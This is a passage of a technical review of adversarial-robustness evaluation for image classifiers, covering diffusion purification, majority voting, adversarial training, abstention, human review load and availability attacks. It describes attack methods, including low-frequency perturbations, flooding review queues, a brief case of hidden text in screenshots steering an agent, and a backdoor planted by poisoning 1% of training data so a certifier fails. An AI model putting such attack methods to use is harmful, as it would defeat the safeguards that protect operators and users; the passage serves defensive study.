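Noise also matters when researchers choose which step of an attack to report. In *Keep It Real* (2025), the accuracy of another diffusion purifier kept fluctuating late in the attack. It averaged 28.1% over steps 50 to 100, but its lowest value was 21.9%. Reporting the lowest value counts the defense's unlucky random draws as part of the attack's success, though a fresh run may not repeat them.

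### Scoring an old attack again

Du and colleagues also rescored images from an earlier attack on diffusion purifiers, *DiffAttack* (2023), which had reported 46.88% accuracy for the continuous purifier. One fresh purification per image gave 55.49%, and a majority vote over 50 gave 61.57%, so 8.6 points of the 14.7-point rise appeared before any voting. Du and colleagues warn that an evaluation can overstate an attack's strength if it records success as soon as a single random purification fails.

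The vote accounts for the other 6.1 points, but DiffAttack wasn't optimised directly against the vote. It relies on approximate gradients and adds a second goal of making the purifier reconstruct the image badly. Under the stronger attack from Du and colleagues in the same comparison, the vote scored 42.75% and a single run 45.69%. The higher accuracy after rescoring therefore shows that DiffAttack was weaker than it had seemed, not that the purifier is robust.

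### A counted majority in DiffBreak

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) take a majority vote over the labels of several purified copies. They call the result a partial but meaningful gain in robustness. The table from Du and colleagues shows losses, but the two groups use different baselines.

On 256 CIFAR-10 images, a majority of ten DiffPure copies was right on 39.45% of attacked images. The baseline of 17.19% counts an image as lost if any of ten purifications fails, which Kassis and colleagues check at every step of the attack. This rule is much harsher than scoring a single run, because if each run on an image is independently right with probability 0.9, all ten are right only 35% of the time. For a guided version of DiffPure, which steers the redrawn image towards the input, accuracy was 16.8% by majority and 7.03% under the any-failure rule.

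The harsher rule makes sense if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one success. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing a random defence only once understates this risk. With $\theta = 0.9$, a single-run system has a 65% chance of erring at least once in ten submissions, while a vote of 51 almost never does. With $\theta = 0.6$, the chances are 99% and about 53%. With $\theta = 0.4$, both systems almost always err at least once. Protection against retries is probably the strongest reason to prefer a vote to a single run, though voting provides it only for images that the model usually gets right.

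Kassis and colleagues also report that larger votes are more robust, whereas Du and colleagues found small losses under the same $L_\infty$ limit. The stopping rule may explain some of the difference, because Kassis and colleagues end an attack as soon as it succeeds. With $\theta = 0.6$, the majority is wrong 17% of the time in a vote of ten but less than 1% of the time in a vote of 128, so repeated checks will soon register a success against the smaller vote.

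The vote did much worse when Kassis and colleagues changed the type of perturbation. They reason that the purifier's noise dilutes changes to individual pixels, which then affect only some of the copies. Their low-frequency attack therefore passes the image through a chain of smoothing filters, which vary from pixel to pixel, and tunes them until the classifier makes an error. The resulting changes spread smoothly over neighbouring pixels and survive most purifications. The attack is limited by a learned measure of visual similarity instead of the limit of 8 brightness steps.

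This attack cut the accuracy of DiffPure with a 128-copy vote to 2.73% and 3.13% on CIFAR-10, depending on the classifier. On ImageNet, with eight-copy votes, accuracy was 0% for all three classifiers. Voting can't help much when an attack works on nearly every copy. *TARO* (2026) also reported 0% accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers under the low-frequency attack, though its own purifier held up much better.

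### Stronger attacks on a single purification

Estimates of DiffPure's robustness fell for years, although the defence did not change. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares earlier estimates with the result of its own attack on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The attack takes 200 steps, averages 20 draws at each step and uses exact gradients. None of these robustness estimates involves a vote.

| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy on attacked images |
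|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| Nie and others, 2022 | 71.29% |
| Chen and others, 2023 | 53.52% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues, 200 steps and 20 draws | 45.83% |
| The same with 40 draws | 45.64% |
| The same with 400 steps | 46.16% |

BPDA does badly because it usually treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that this is far from true of diffusion models. Voting can make the resulting error larger. In the study by Du and colleagues, a majority vote over 50 runs scored 86.08% under a BPDA attack and 41.76% under the exact-gradient one.

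Doubling the draws or steps didn't strengthen the attack by Li and colleagues, which suggests that it had reached the limit of its method, though other methods can still do better. Yuezhang and Wei cite an estimate of 16.8% for an attacker who knows the purifier's random draws and so faces a fixed function instead of a random one. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) proposed this setting.

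Yuezhang and Wei split the measured robustness into two parts. One part remains when the draws are fixed, and they consider only this part genuine. The other exists because the attacker must use directions averaged over many draws, which fit any particular draw poorly. They argue that averaging over more draws doesn't solve this problem for the attacker. Comparing 45.83% with 16.8% suggests that the second part accounts for well over half of DiffPure's measured robustness, although the two figures come from different evaluations.

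The same question arises for methods that add randomness on purpose. In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) found that robust accuracy rose with the share of fresh noise in each purification step. They take this as evidence of a stronger defence, but on Yuezhang and Wei's account, some of the gain may only reflect worse directions for the attacker.

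Researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in these tests. An attacker who can't predict the random draws faces a harder problem, so an operator who keeps them fresh and secret gets some protection, at least until someone finds a better search method. An operator who fixes the random seed to make decisions reproducible loses this protection if the seed leaks. A vote over fixed draws is a deterministic function, so an attacker who has the seed can optimise against it directly.

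### Gains over the undefended model

The undefended model is the easiest baseline to beat. In tests by Li and colleagues, an undefended classifier labelled 97.02% of ordinary images correctly and none of the attacked ones. DiffPure raised accuracy on attacked images to 42.2% without a vote. A paper that compared a vote over purified copies only with the undefended model could report a gain of around 40 points, even if voting had reduced accuracy compared with a single purified run.

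Voting helps on ordinary images. The classifier used by Du and colleagues was right on 95.10% of their CIFAR-10 images without a purifier, about 89% with one purification and 93.33% with 50, so the extra runs recovered most of the accuracy lost to purification.

Votes without a purifier start from lower accuracy. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling* (2021), Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues averaged an ordinary classifier's scores over an image and its flipped and shifted copies. They lowered the attack limit to 2 brightness steps because the undefended model gets almost everything wrong at the usual 8. Averaging raised accuracy on attacked images from 16.18% to 29.81% on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.72% to 1.68% on CIFAR-100.

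Gains over an undefended model also depend on what the attacker knows. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested single transformations on web-shop pages for software agents. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell from 40.0% when attackers didn't know the transformation to 8.3% when they did. With Gaussian noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, so these figures are rough, but the drops are too large to be due to chance.

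### Against adversarially trained models

Adversarial training attacks the model during training and teaches it the right labels for the attacked images. The finished model needs only one run per input. Li and colleagues compared four such models, dating from 2020 to 2023, with purifiers on CIFAR-10. The four scored between 64.26% and 70.72% at the usual limit of 8 brightness steps, though newer models may do better. The table includes the lowest and highest scorers of the four, along with ADBM, a purifier that Li and colleagues fine-tuned to turn noisy attacked images back into clean ones.

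| Model | Ordinary images | $L_\infty$ attack, 8 steps | $L_1$ attack, limit 12 | $L_2$ attack, limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.02% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained, 2021 | 88.54% | 64.26% | 12.06% | 32.29% |
| Adversarially trained, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure, no vote | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM, no vote | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

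The best adversarially trained model beats DiffPure by 28.5 points on the kind of attack it was trained against and loses by more than 30 points on the other two. Adversarial training is therefore the better choice if the operator knows which kind of attack to expect. Voting would probably widen the gaps in both directions, because DiffPure is right less than half the time under the $L_\infty$ attack and more than half the time under the $L_2$ attack. In the study by Du and colleagues, voting over 50 runs lowered DiffPure's accuracy in the first case and raised it in the second.

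Li and colleagues used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained models and their own attack on the purifiers. This seems fair, because AutoAttack tends to do badly against random defences, so using it on both would have made the purifiers look more robust than they are.

The ranking also changes when the attacker can't compute gradients. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, Li and colleagues ran three attacks that only query the model and one that transfers images prepared on an undefended model. DiffPure averaged 92.20% accuracy against these attacks. They report 81.38% for the best adversarially trained model, but that average appears to include its accuracy on ordinary images. Its average over the four attacks alone is 77.8%, so DiffPure's lead is larger than reported. But the attackers in these tests knew nothing about the purifier, and DiffPure's random answers also make it hard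 for a querying attacker to tell which changes help.

Adversarial training didn't stop the low-frequency attack either. When Kassis and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack cut accuracy to 0.78%.

### Voting with an adversarially trained model

An operator can also combine voting with adversarial training. Pérez and colleagues took seven published CIFAR-10 defences based on adversarial training and averaged each model's scores over flipped and shifted copies of the input. They ran AutoAttack on the whole averaged system, so the attacker knew the combination rule. The flips and shifts are fixed and only move pixels, so gradients pass through them without approximation.

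Every model improved by 1.26 to 2.74 points. The strongest rose from 63.29% to 64.55%, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Pérez and colleagues report results for each model's best set of copies, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

A few runs gave most of the benefit. For TRADES, one of the seven, adding a single flipped copy raised robust accuracy from 53.11% to 54.81%. Eight runs, using flips and shifts together, reached 55.49%. Adding one shifted copy without a flip gained only 0.24 points.

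Pérez and colleagues varied the strength of the attack to check whether averaging had merely hidden the gradient. The averaged model's accuracy fell to 0.01% at 64 brightness steps, and attacks that use gradients did better than the one that doesn't. Both results are signs that the attacks were working properly.

The transformations had to match the model's training. TRADES was trained on flipped and shifted images but not on blurred ones, and averaging with blurred copies lowered its robust accuracy by 2.90 to 7.40 points. When Pérez and colleagues trained a version without shifted images, adding shifted copies reduced its robust accuracy from 48.64% to between 41.39% and 47.04%.

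This need not contradict the finding by Gao and others that training on a transformation weakens it as a defence, because the defences they studied rely on the transformation to disrupt the attack. In the models used by Pérez and colleagues, most of the robustness probably comes from adversarial training, and the extra copies help only if the model can classify them reliably.

### What a fair comparison needs

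A fair comparison first requires equal computation. An adversarially trained classifier runs once per input. A vote over 50 DiffPure copies, with 100 denoising steps each, takes 5,000 runs of the diffusion network and 50 runs of the classifier. The same amount of computation could instead be used to run a much larger adversarially trained model or to average several of them.

Purification can take much less computation. Li and colleagues found that a deterministic sampler with a single denoising step gave 41.41% robust accuracy, compared with 41.21% for 100 steps. Purifying fifty copies with one step each takes half as many runs of the diffusion model as purifying one copy with 100 steps. A comparison should therefore use an efficient version of the vote and report how accuracy changes with the number of runs.

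The attacker has to know about the vote and optimise against the decision the system releases. If the defence is random, the attacker should use exact gradients where possible and average over enough draws. The evaluator should score the saved images with fresh draws, so that neither side benefits from luck during the search. If the attacker may resubmit an image, the evaluator should state how often and allow the same number of attempts against every system. The perturbation limit also has to match, because an operator can learn little from comparing a vote tested at 2 brightness steps with a model tested at 8.

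Abstentions need a separate column in the results table. All the votes above always return an answer, but an adjudicator can withhold one when the majority is narrow. If a vote answers 35 of 100 attacked images correctly, answers 25 wrongly and withholds 40, its robust accuracy is 35% when only right answers count, or 75% when withheld answers also count as successes. An adversarially trained model that gets 70 right and 30 wrong would look far better by the first measure and slightly worse by the second.

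That model could also withhold its least confident answers. If it withheld 40, half of them wrong, it would release 50 right answers and 10 wrong ones, compared with 35 and 25 for the vote. Comparing the systems at the same coverage on attacked images shows which releases fewer errors. The evaluator should also report how many answers each withholds on ordinary images.

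## What happens to flagged inputs: review load, cost and forced disagreement

Every abstention creates work for a person or another system. How much of that work is worthwhile depends mainly on how rare attacks are. Take a service that receives a million inputs a day, 100 of them attacks that would succeed. With a detection rate of 85% and a false flag rate of 5%, close to the results for feature squeezing in 2017, the adjudicator flags 85 attacks and about 50,000 ordinary inputs. Only about one flag in 590 is real. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false flag rate, the share of flags that are real is

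$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} .$$

When attacks are this rare, detecting more of them hardly raises the share of flags that are real attacks. Even if the system flagged every attack, only about one flag in 500 would be real, whereas halving the false flag rate would make it one in 295.

Benchmarks tend to hide how many flags are false alarms because they contain far more attacks than most services would see. Kadvil and Tal found that when half of the images were attacked, about 96% of the images VALD flagged were real attacks. When 5% were attacked, that figure fell to 57%, although overall accuracy was still above 96%. With one attack in 10,000 images, the same detector would produce about 400 false alarms for each attack it caught.

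A team that can review 500 items a day can handle the 85 attacks and 415 false flags. That allows a false flag rate of about 0.04%, or one ordinary input in 2,400. The calibration rule for thresholds requires at least 2,400 ordinary inputs to set a threshold for that rate. The higher threshold would also miss more attacks. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught only 61.9% of attacks at a false flag rate of 1.28%, which is 30 times the rate this team could handle.

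If the operator kept the 5% threshold and the team reviewed 500 randomly chosen flags a day, the team would find fewer than one attack a day on average. Reviewing the 500 inputs with the highest disagreement scores should work better, but it amounts to raising the threshold, so attacks with low scores would still get through. A second automatic check could shorten the queue, but it would have to clear more than 99% of the false flags while still flagging nearly all the attacks. VALD's second check clears at most about a fifth of the clean images that reach it.

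### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer needs the original input at full size, each variant with its output, and the disagreement score next to the threshold. The display should also mark which variant's output differed, since this is often the best clue to the cause. If only a cropped copy gave a different label, the crop may have cut off the object. If an agent proposed sending an email when shown the original screenshot but not the posterised copy, the reviewer should look for hidden text, which a higher-contrast copy may reveal.

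A reviewer may be unable to tell whether a flagged image is an attack if the perturbation is imperceptible. Nobody can see a change of 2 brightness steps in 255, and amplifying it would require the clean image, which the reviewer doesn't have. Subtracting a smoothed copy from the input doesn't isolate the perturbation either, because the difference also contains the picture's own edges and texture.

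Reviewers can usually label an image more easily than they can tell whether it was attacked, because a perturbation made to fool a model leaves a dog looking like a dog. Their label supplies the right answer even if they miss the attack. If it differs from the model's answer on the original image, the model was probably wrong, though the difference doesn't show whether an attack caused the error. For a software agent, the reviewer would instead judge whether the proposed action serves the user's request.

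### How well people handle deferred cases

Studies of selective prediction, in which a model answers some cases and defers the rest to people, usually estimate the combined accuracy from labels that people gave while working alone. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people perform the same when they know about the model. Each of 198 participants saw 80 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, 20 with each of four kinds of message, and judged whether each photograph contained an animal. The model had deferred on all of these photographs because its score fell in an uncertain range.

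Without any message, participants were right 58.4% of the time. When the message said only that the model had deferred, accuracy rose to 61.9%, perhaps because people looked more carefully. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy from an average of 60.2% without it to 57.8% with it. The drop came from photographs that the model got wrong. On these, participants were right about half the time under the other messages, but only 41.9% when they saw the prediction without being told of the deferral.

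A reviewer of flagged inputs needs to see the model's outputs on the altered copies to understand the disagreement, but may give a worse answer after seeing them. An interface could avoid this by asking for the reviewer's own answer before showing the outputs.

Reviewers can also make mistakes on the same inputs as the model. When Bondi and colleagues withheld the prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time on the full collection, so that figure would greatly overestimate accuracy on deferred photographs. The gap may be smaller elsewhere, because the experiment used equal numbers of photographs that the model got right and wrong. An attacked photograph of a dog in plain view should also be much easier for a person to identify than a distant gazelle.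 But at realistic attack rates, nearly all flags come from ordinary inputs, many of which may be hard for people too.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found that telling people about a deferral can also change the kind of mistake they make. They gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have any combination of three common causes. The clinicians treated three patients without AI, then six more with either all the model's predictions or a version that replaced the wrong ones with the message "the model defers to you". The results below cover only the causes that the model got wrong or deferred on.

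| | Without AI | Wrong prediction shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. When the model deferred on a condition, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had ticked a box confirming that the withheld prediction could be positive or negative. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue may explain part of the difference, though it would have to increase missed treatments without increasing unneeded ones. Among clinicians who had used such tools before, the rate of missed treatments rose by only 2 points, compared with 13 for the others. Jabbour and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because the study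 was too small for formal subgroup tests. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, which may explain some of the difference.

Bondi and colleagues deferred the whole question, while Jabbour and colleagues hid only one of the model's predictions and left others for the same patient on the screen. A consensus system that released the undisputed parts of a caption but withheld a disputed number would resemble the clinical study, and a reader might wrongly guess the number from the rest. Neither study tested the effect of rare attacks. A reviewer who finds 589 harmless items for every attack will probably start to expect harmless ones, so an operator may want to slip known attacks into the queue and measure how many the reviewers catch.

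### Alternatives to human review

Many services don't have enough time for human review. At ten seconds per item, 50,000 flags a day would take 139 hours, a full day's work for 17 people. Review is much more manageable when a smaller share of inputs is deferred. Bondi and colleagues estimate that deferring 1% of a month's camera images would leave about 1,000 to review, which would take at most three hours, compared with 302 hours for all 109,000 at ten seconds each. With their own figure of one second for easy images, reviewing all of them would still take about 33 hours.

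The alternatives suit different situations.

| Action after a flag | When it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | The answer can wait and a person can judge the input | Reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases |
| Slower or hardened model | The system must answer quickly | The second model can make the same mistake |
| Safe default, such as refusing a login | Doing nothing is cheap and harmless | Repeated defaults stop the service |
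| Asking the user | The user is the victim and knows what they wanted | The user may be the attacker |

Asking the user suits the screenshot agent, since the user can say whether they meant to send a payment. It makes little sense for jailbreaks, because the person confirming the request would be the one who wrote it. Whether a default is safe also depends on the setting. Stopping a car because it can't read a sign may be safe in a car park but dangerous on a motorway.

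Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, divide such fallbacks into those that give worse answers and those that use more resources or give no answer. If the system abstains on a share $a$ of inputs, its average utility $u$ and cost $c$ are

$$u = (1-a)\,u_{\text{model}} + a\,u_{\text{fallback}}, \qquad c = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}} .$$

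Suppose the main model is right 95% of the time and the fallback 70%. With 5% abstention, the system is right 93.75% of the time. If an attacker raises abstention to 90%, accuracy falls to 72.5%. These accuracy estimates may be optimistic, because flagged inputs tend to be hard and the fallback will probably do worse on them than on average. If the model takes 10 milliseconds per input and a person takes 10 seconds, reviewing the flagged 5% takes 50 times as long in total as running the model on every input.

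### Running cost and delay

A system that compares the original with $K$ variants makes $K+1$ model calls per input, so ten variants make it about eleven times as expensive to run. Staging avoids most of this cost. If a cheap first test passes 95% of clean inputs after a single call and sends the rest to all eleven, the mean is

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 11 = 1.5 \text{ calls.}$$

More generally, the mean is $1 + aK$, where $a$ is the share of inputs that fail the first test.

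VALD comes close to this because its first test runs only the vision encoder on the variants, which takes about 0.1 seconds. If 5% of clean images go through every stage, its running times imply a mean of just under 3 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 without a defence. Attacked images raise the mean because nearly all of them go through every stage. Kadvil and Tal report a mean of 3.8 seconds when 5% of images are attacked and 12.8 seconds when half are.

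Running the tests in stages also limits detection, because an attack that the first test misses never reaches the later ones. If the first test catches 95% of attacks and the later tests catch 90% of those, the system catches 85.5% overall.

In a staged system, using six variants instead of ten lowers the mean only from 1.5 calls to 1.3. In VALD, the caption quality score under MF-ii, the attack on the vision encoder, was 0.716 with either number. Under the crop-based M-Attack, the score was 0.608 with six variants and 0.673 with ten, but fell to 0.640 with twelve. Kadvil and Tal suggest that when many captions repeat the same error, the model that merges them may no longer treat it as an outlier.

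Running the variants in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. The system still has to wait for the slowest run, which matters when a model's replies vary in length. If each run independently has a 5% chance of taking more than three seconds, at least one of eleven runs will do so 43% of the time. A quorum rule can shorten the wait by letting the system answer as soon as enough runs agree.

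Stopping early can also save computation. In a majority vote of eleven, six matching answers settle the result. If each run gives the majority answer 95% of the time, a system that makes the runs one after another needs about 6.3 on average. Under unanimity, the system can stop at the first disagreement but must complete all eleven runs before releasing an answer, so it saves computation only on flagged inputs, which are normally a small minority. Running the variants in small batches is faster than running them one at a time, but may use a few more runs.

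A statistical vote needs more care, because each extra look at the count is another chance to mistake a lucky lead for a real one. For PREDICT, the smoothing procedure that votes over noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues measured abstention rates of 12%, 4% and 1% with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 draws. An operator could start with 100 draws, take 1,000 fresh ones if PREDICT abstains, and take 10,000 more if it abstains again. The mean would be at most

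$$100 + 0.12 \times 1{,}000 + 0.04 \times 10{,}000 = 620 \text{ draws,}$$

and the system would still abstain on no more than about 1% of images. The allowed chance of returning a class other than the true majority would rise from 0.1% to at most 0.3%, because the system may run three tests. However, an attacker who can keep the vote close to a tie can make the system take all 11,100 draws and still abstain.

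### Attacks that aim for abstention

An attacker who can't make the system release a wrong answer may still be able to stop it from answering, which is called an availability attack. If every variant must agree, the attacker only has to change the output on one, so the attack is as hard as fooling the easiest variant. Each additional variant can make a wrong answer harder to obtain, but it also gives the attacker another way to cause a disagreement. Requiring only four out of five variants to agree makes the system harder to block, because the attacker has to change two outputs.

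Cohen and colleagues point out that PREDICT has this weakness even within its certified radius, because an attack can make the majority very narrow without changing which class leads. With noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ and a vote split 90% to 10%, the certified radius is 0.64. An attack of length 0.6 can then leave the leading class with only 53% of the vote. With 100 draws, PREDICT needs at least 67 votes for one class, so it would abstain more than 99% of the time.

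They suggest certifying a radius within which the leader keeps a clear margin. Requiring a true share of at least 80% after the attack, for example, gives

$$\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - \Phi^{-1}(0.8)\big) \approx 0.22 ,$$

and with an 80% share, PREDICT almost always answers from 100 draws. An operator could therefore guarantee the majority class against attacks up to 0.64, but could promise to keep answering only up to about a third of that length.

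Lorenz and colleagues study an attack that starts before deployment. The system they attack uses a certifier, which tries to prove that no change to the input below a set limit can alter the label. If the proof fails, the system abstains. They plant a backdoor in the classifier so that a small white square in the corner of an image makes the proof fail. An attacker who controls training can optimise for this directly, while one who can only add training data inserts images with the square and random labels. These images make up 1% of the data. The model can't learn a consistent answer for images with the square, so its predictions on them become unstable.

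The table shows the share of MNIST digits for which the certifier could prove the label stable. The models had been trained to make such proofs easier. The limits are on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack on training | Limit per pixel | Ordinary digits | Digits with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 97.3% | 97.2% |
| 1% poisoned data | 0.02 | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| None | 0.04 | 95.7% | 95.7% |
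| Attacker controls training | 0.04 | 95.6% | 10.5% |

The poisoning hardly changed the results on ordinary digits, so testing on them would not reveal it. It was less reliable at higher limits. At a limit of 0.05, the certifier still passed 93.6% of the digits with the square. But the poisoned models labelled only 8.8% of the digits with the square correctly on average over the five limits tested, so most of the answers released at 0.05 would have been wrong. Across their experiments, Lorenz and colleagues report drops of up to 95 percentage points in the certified share, and the existing backdoor defences they tried had little or no effect.

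They did not test systems that compare transformed copies. A model with unstable predictions would probably give conflicting answers there too, but an attacker may not need a backdoor to cause that. A detector from Koo and colleagues flagged more than three-quarters of unattacked ImageNet pictures that had been darkened. Someone who submitted 10,000 such images could add at least 7,500 items to the review queue and hide a real attack among them. A team that reviews 500 items a day would need 15 days to clear 7,500.

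Several replies are possible, each with a limit.

- The operator can cap how many flagged inputs each account may add to the queue. With a cap of five a day, adding 7,500 items in one day would take 1,500 accounts. The cap doesn't help if the attacker can alter other people's inputs. Lorenz and colleagues give the examples of a sticker on a road sign, which forces every passing driver to take over, and a trigger in a software library, which sends every app that uses it to manual malware review.
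- The operator can send flagged inputs to a fallback model, which keeps the service running. But this lets the attacker choose when the weaker model answers, so the operator needs to test how the fallback behaves under attack.
- Where delay does harm, an evaluation can count forced abstentions as failures. A withheld photo caption may cost almost nothing, but a perception system that abstains in moving traffic has failed even if it never reports a wrong object.

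### The trade-off between errors and abstentions

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, define two kinds of error for a classifier that can abstain. Natural error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$, is the share of ordinary inputs that it mislabels or withholds. Adversarial error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}$, is the share of inputs that an attacker can alter, within a limit $\epsilon$, so that the classifier releases a wrong label. They propose minimising

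$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}} ,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to attacks. Always abstaining reduces adversarial error to zero but makes natural error 100%.

Their simplest system takes an adversarially trained classifier and abstains on any input within a distance $\gamma^*$ of a class boundary. Give each ordinary input a signed margin, its distance from the boundary, with a minus sign if its label is wrong. If $F(r)$ is the share of inputs with a signed margin below $r$, then

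$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} = F(\gamma^*), \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}} \le F(\epsilon - \gamma^*) .$$

The first result holds because the system gives the right answer only when the signed margin exceeds $\gamma^*$. The second holds because an attack can lower the signed margin by at most $\epsilon$, and the system releases a wrong label only if the margin ends up below $-\gamma^*$. The margin must therefore have started below $\epsilon - \gamma^*$. Raising $\gamma^*$ increases natural error and lowers the bound on adversarial error.

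Laidlaw and Feizi also trained networks with an extra "abstain" class, a method they call CARL. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps.

| System | Ordinary images right | Withheld | Wrong | Attacker can cause a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Abstains within 4 steps of a boundary | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
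| Abstains within 8 steps | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, $\lambda = 1/2$ | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| CARL, $\lambda = 1$ | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

CARL did slightly better overall, and it needs only one run per input, whereas the distance rule has to attack each input to estimate its margin. But both methods had to abstain on nearly half of the ordinary images to bring adversarial error down to about 12%. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that, for two-class problems, a trade-off of this kind exists for any classifier with an abstain option.

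Neither kind of error counts forced abstentions. Under the distance rule, an attacker can move an input $\epsilon$ closer to the boundary, so the system is certain to keep giving the right answer only if the signed margin exceeds $\epsilon + \gamma^*$. The attacker can therefore stop the system from answering correctly on a share $F(\epsilon + \gamma^*)$ of inputs. This share is about half when the system never abstains. If the margins follow a bell curve, which Laidlaw and Feizi found fits well at small distances, the share rises to nearly two-thirds with $\gamma^* = 4$ and about three-quarters with $\gamma^* = 8$. Widening the abstention zone prevents wrong answers but makes the service easier to block.

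The right $\lambda$ depends on how common attacks are. Moving from no abstention to $\gamma^* = 4$ lowers adversarial error by 21.7 points and raises natural error by 14.2, which is worthwhile if $\lambda$ is above about 0.65. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, $\lambda$ reaches that value only when a wrong answer under attack does about 6,500 times as much harm as losing an ordinary answer.

This calculation counts a withheld answer as a wrong one, which is too harsh if a reviewer can supply the right answer. At $\gamma^* = 4$, the system withholds answers for 30.1% of ordinary images, and it would otherwise have mislabeled slightly more than half of those. If a wrong answer costs the operator at least twice as much as a review, the operator would benefit from this threshold even without attackers.
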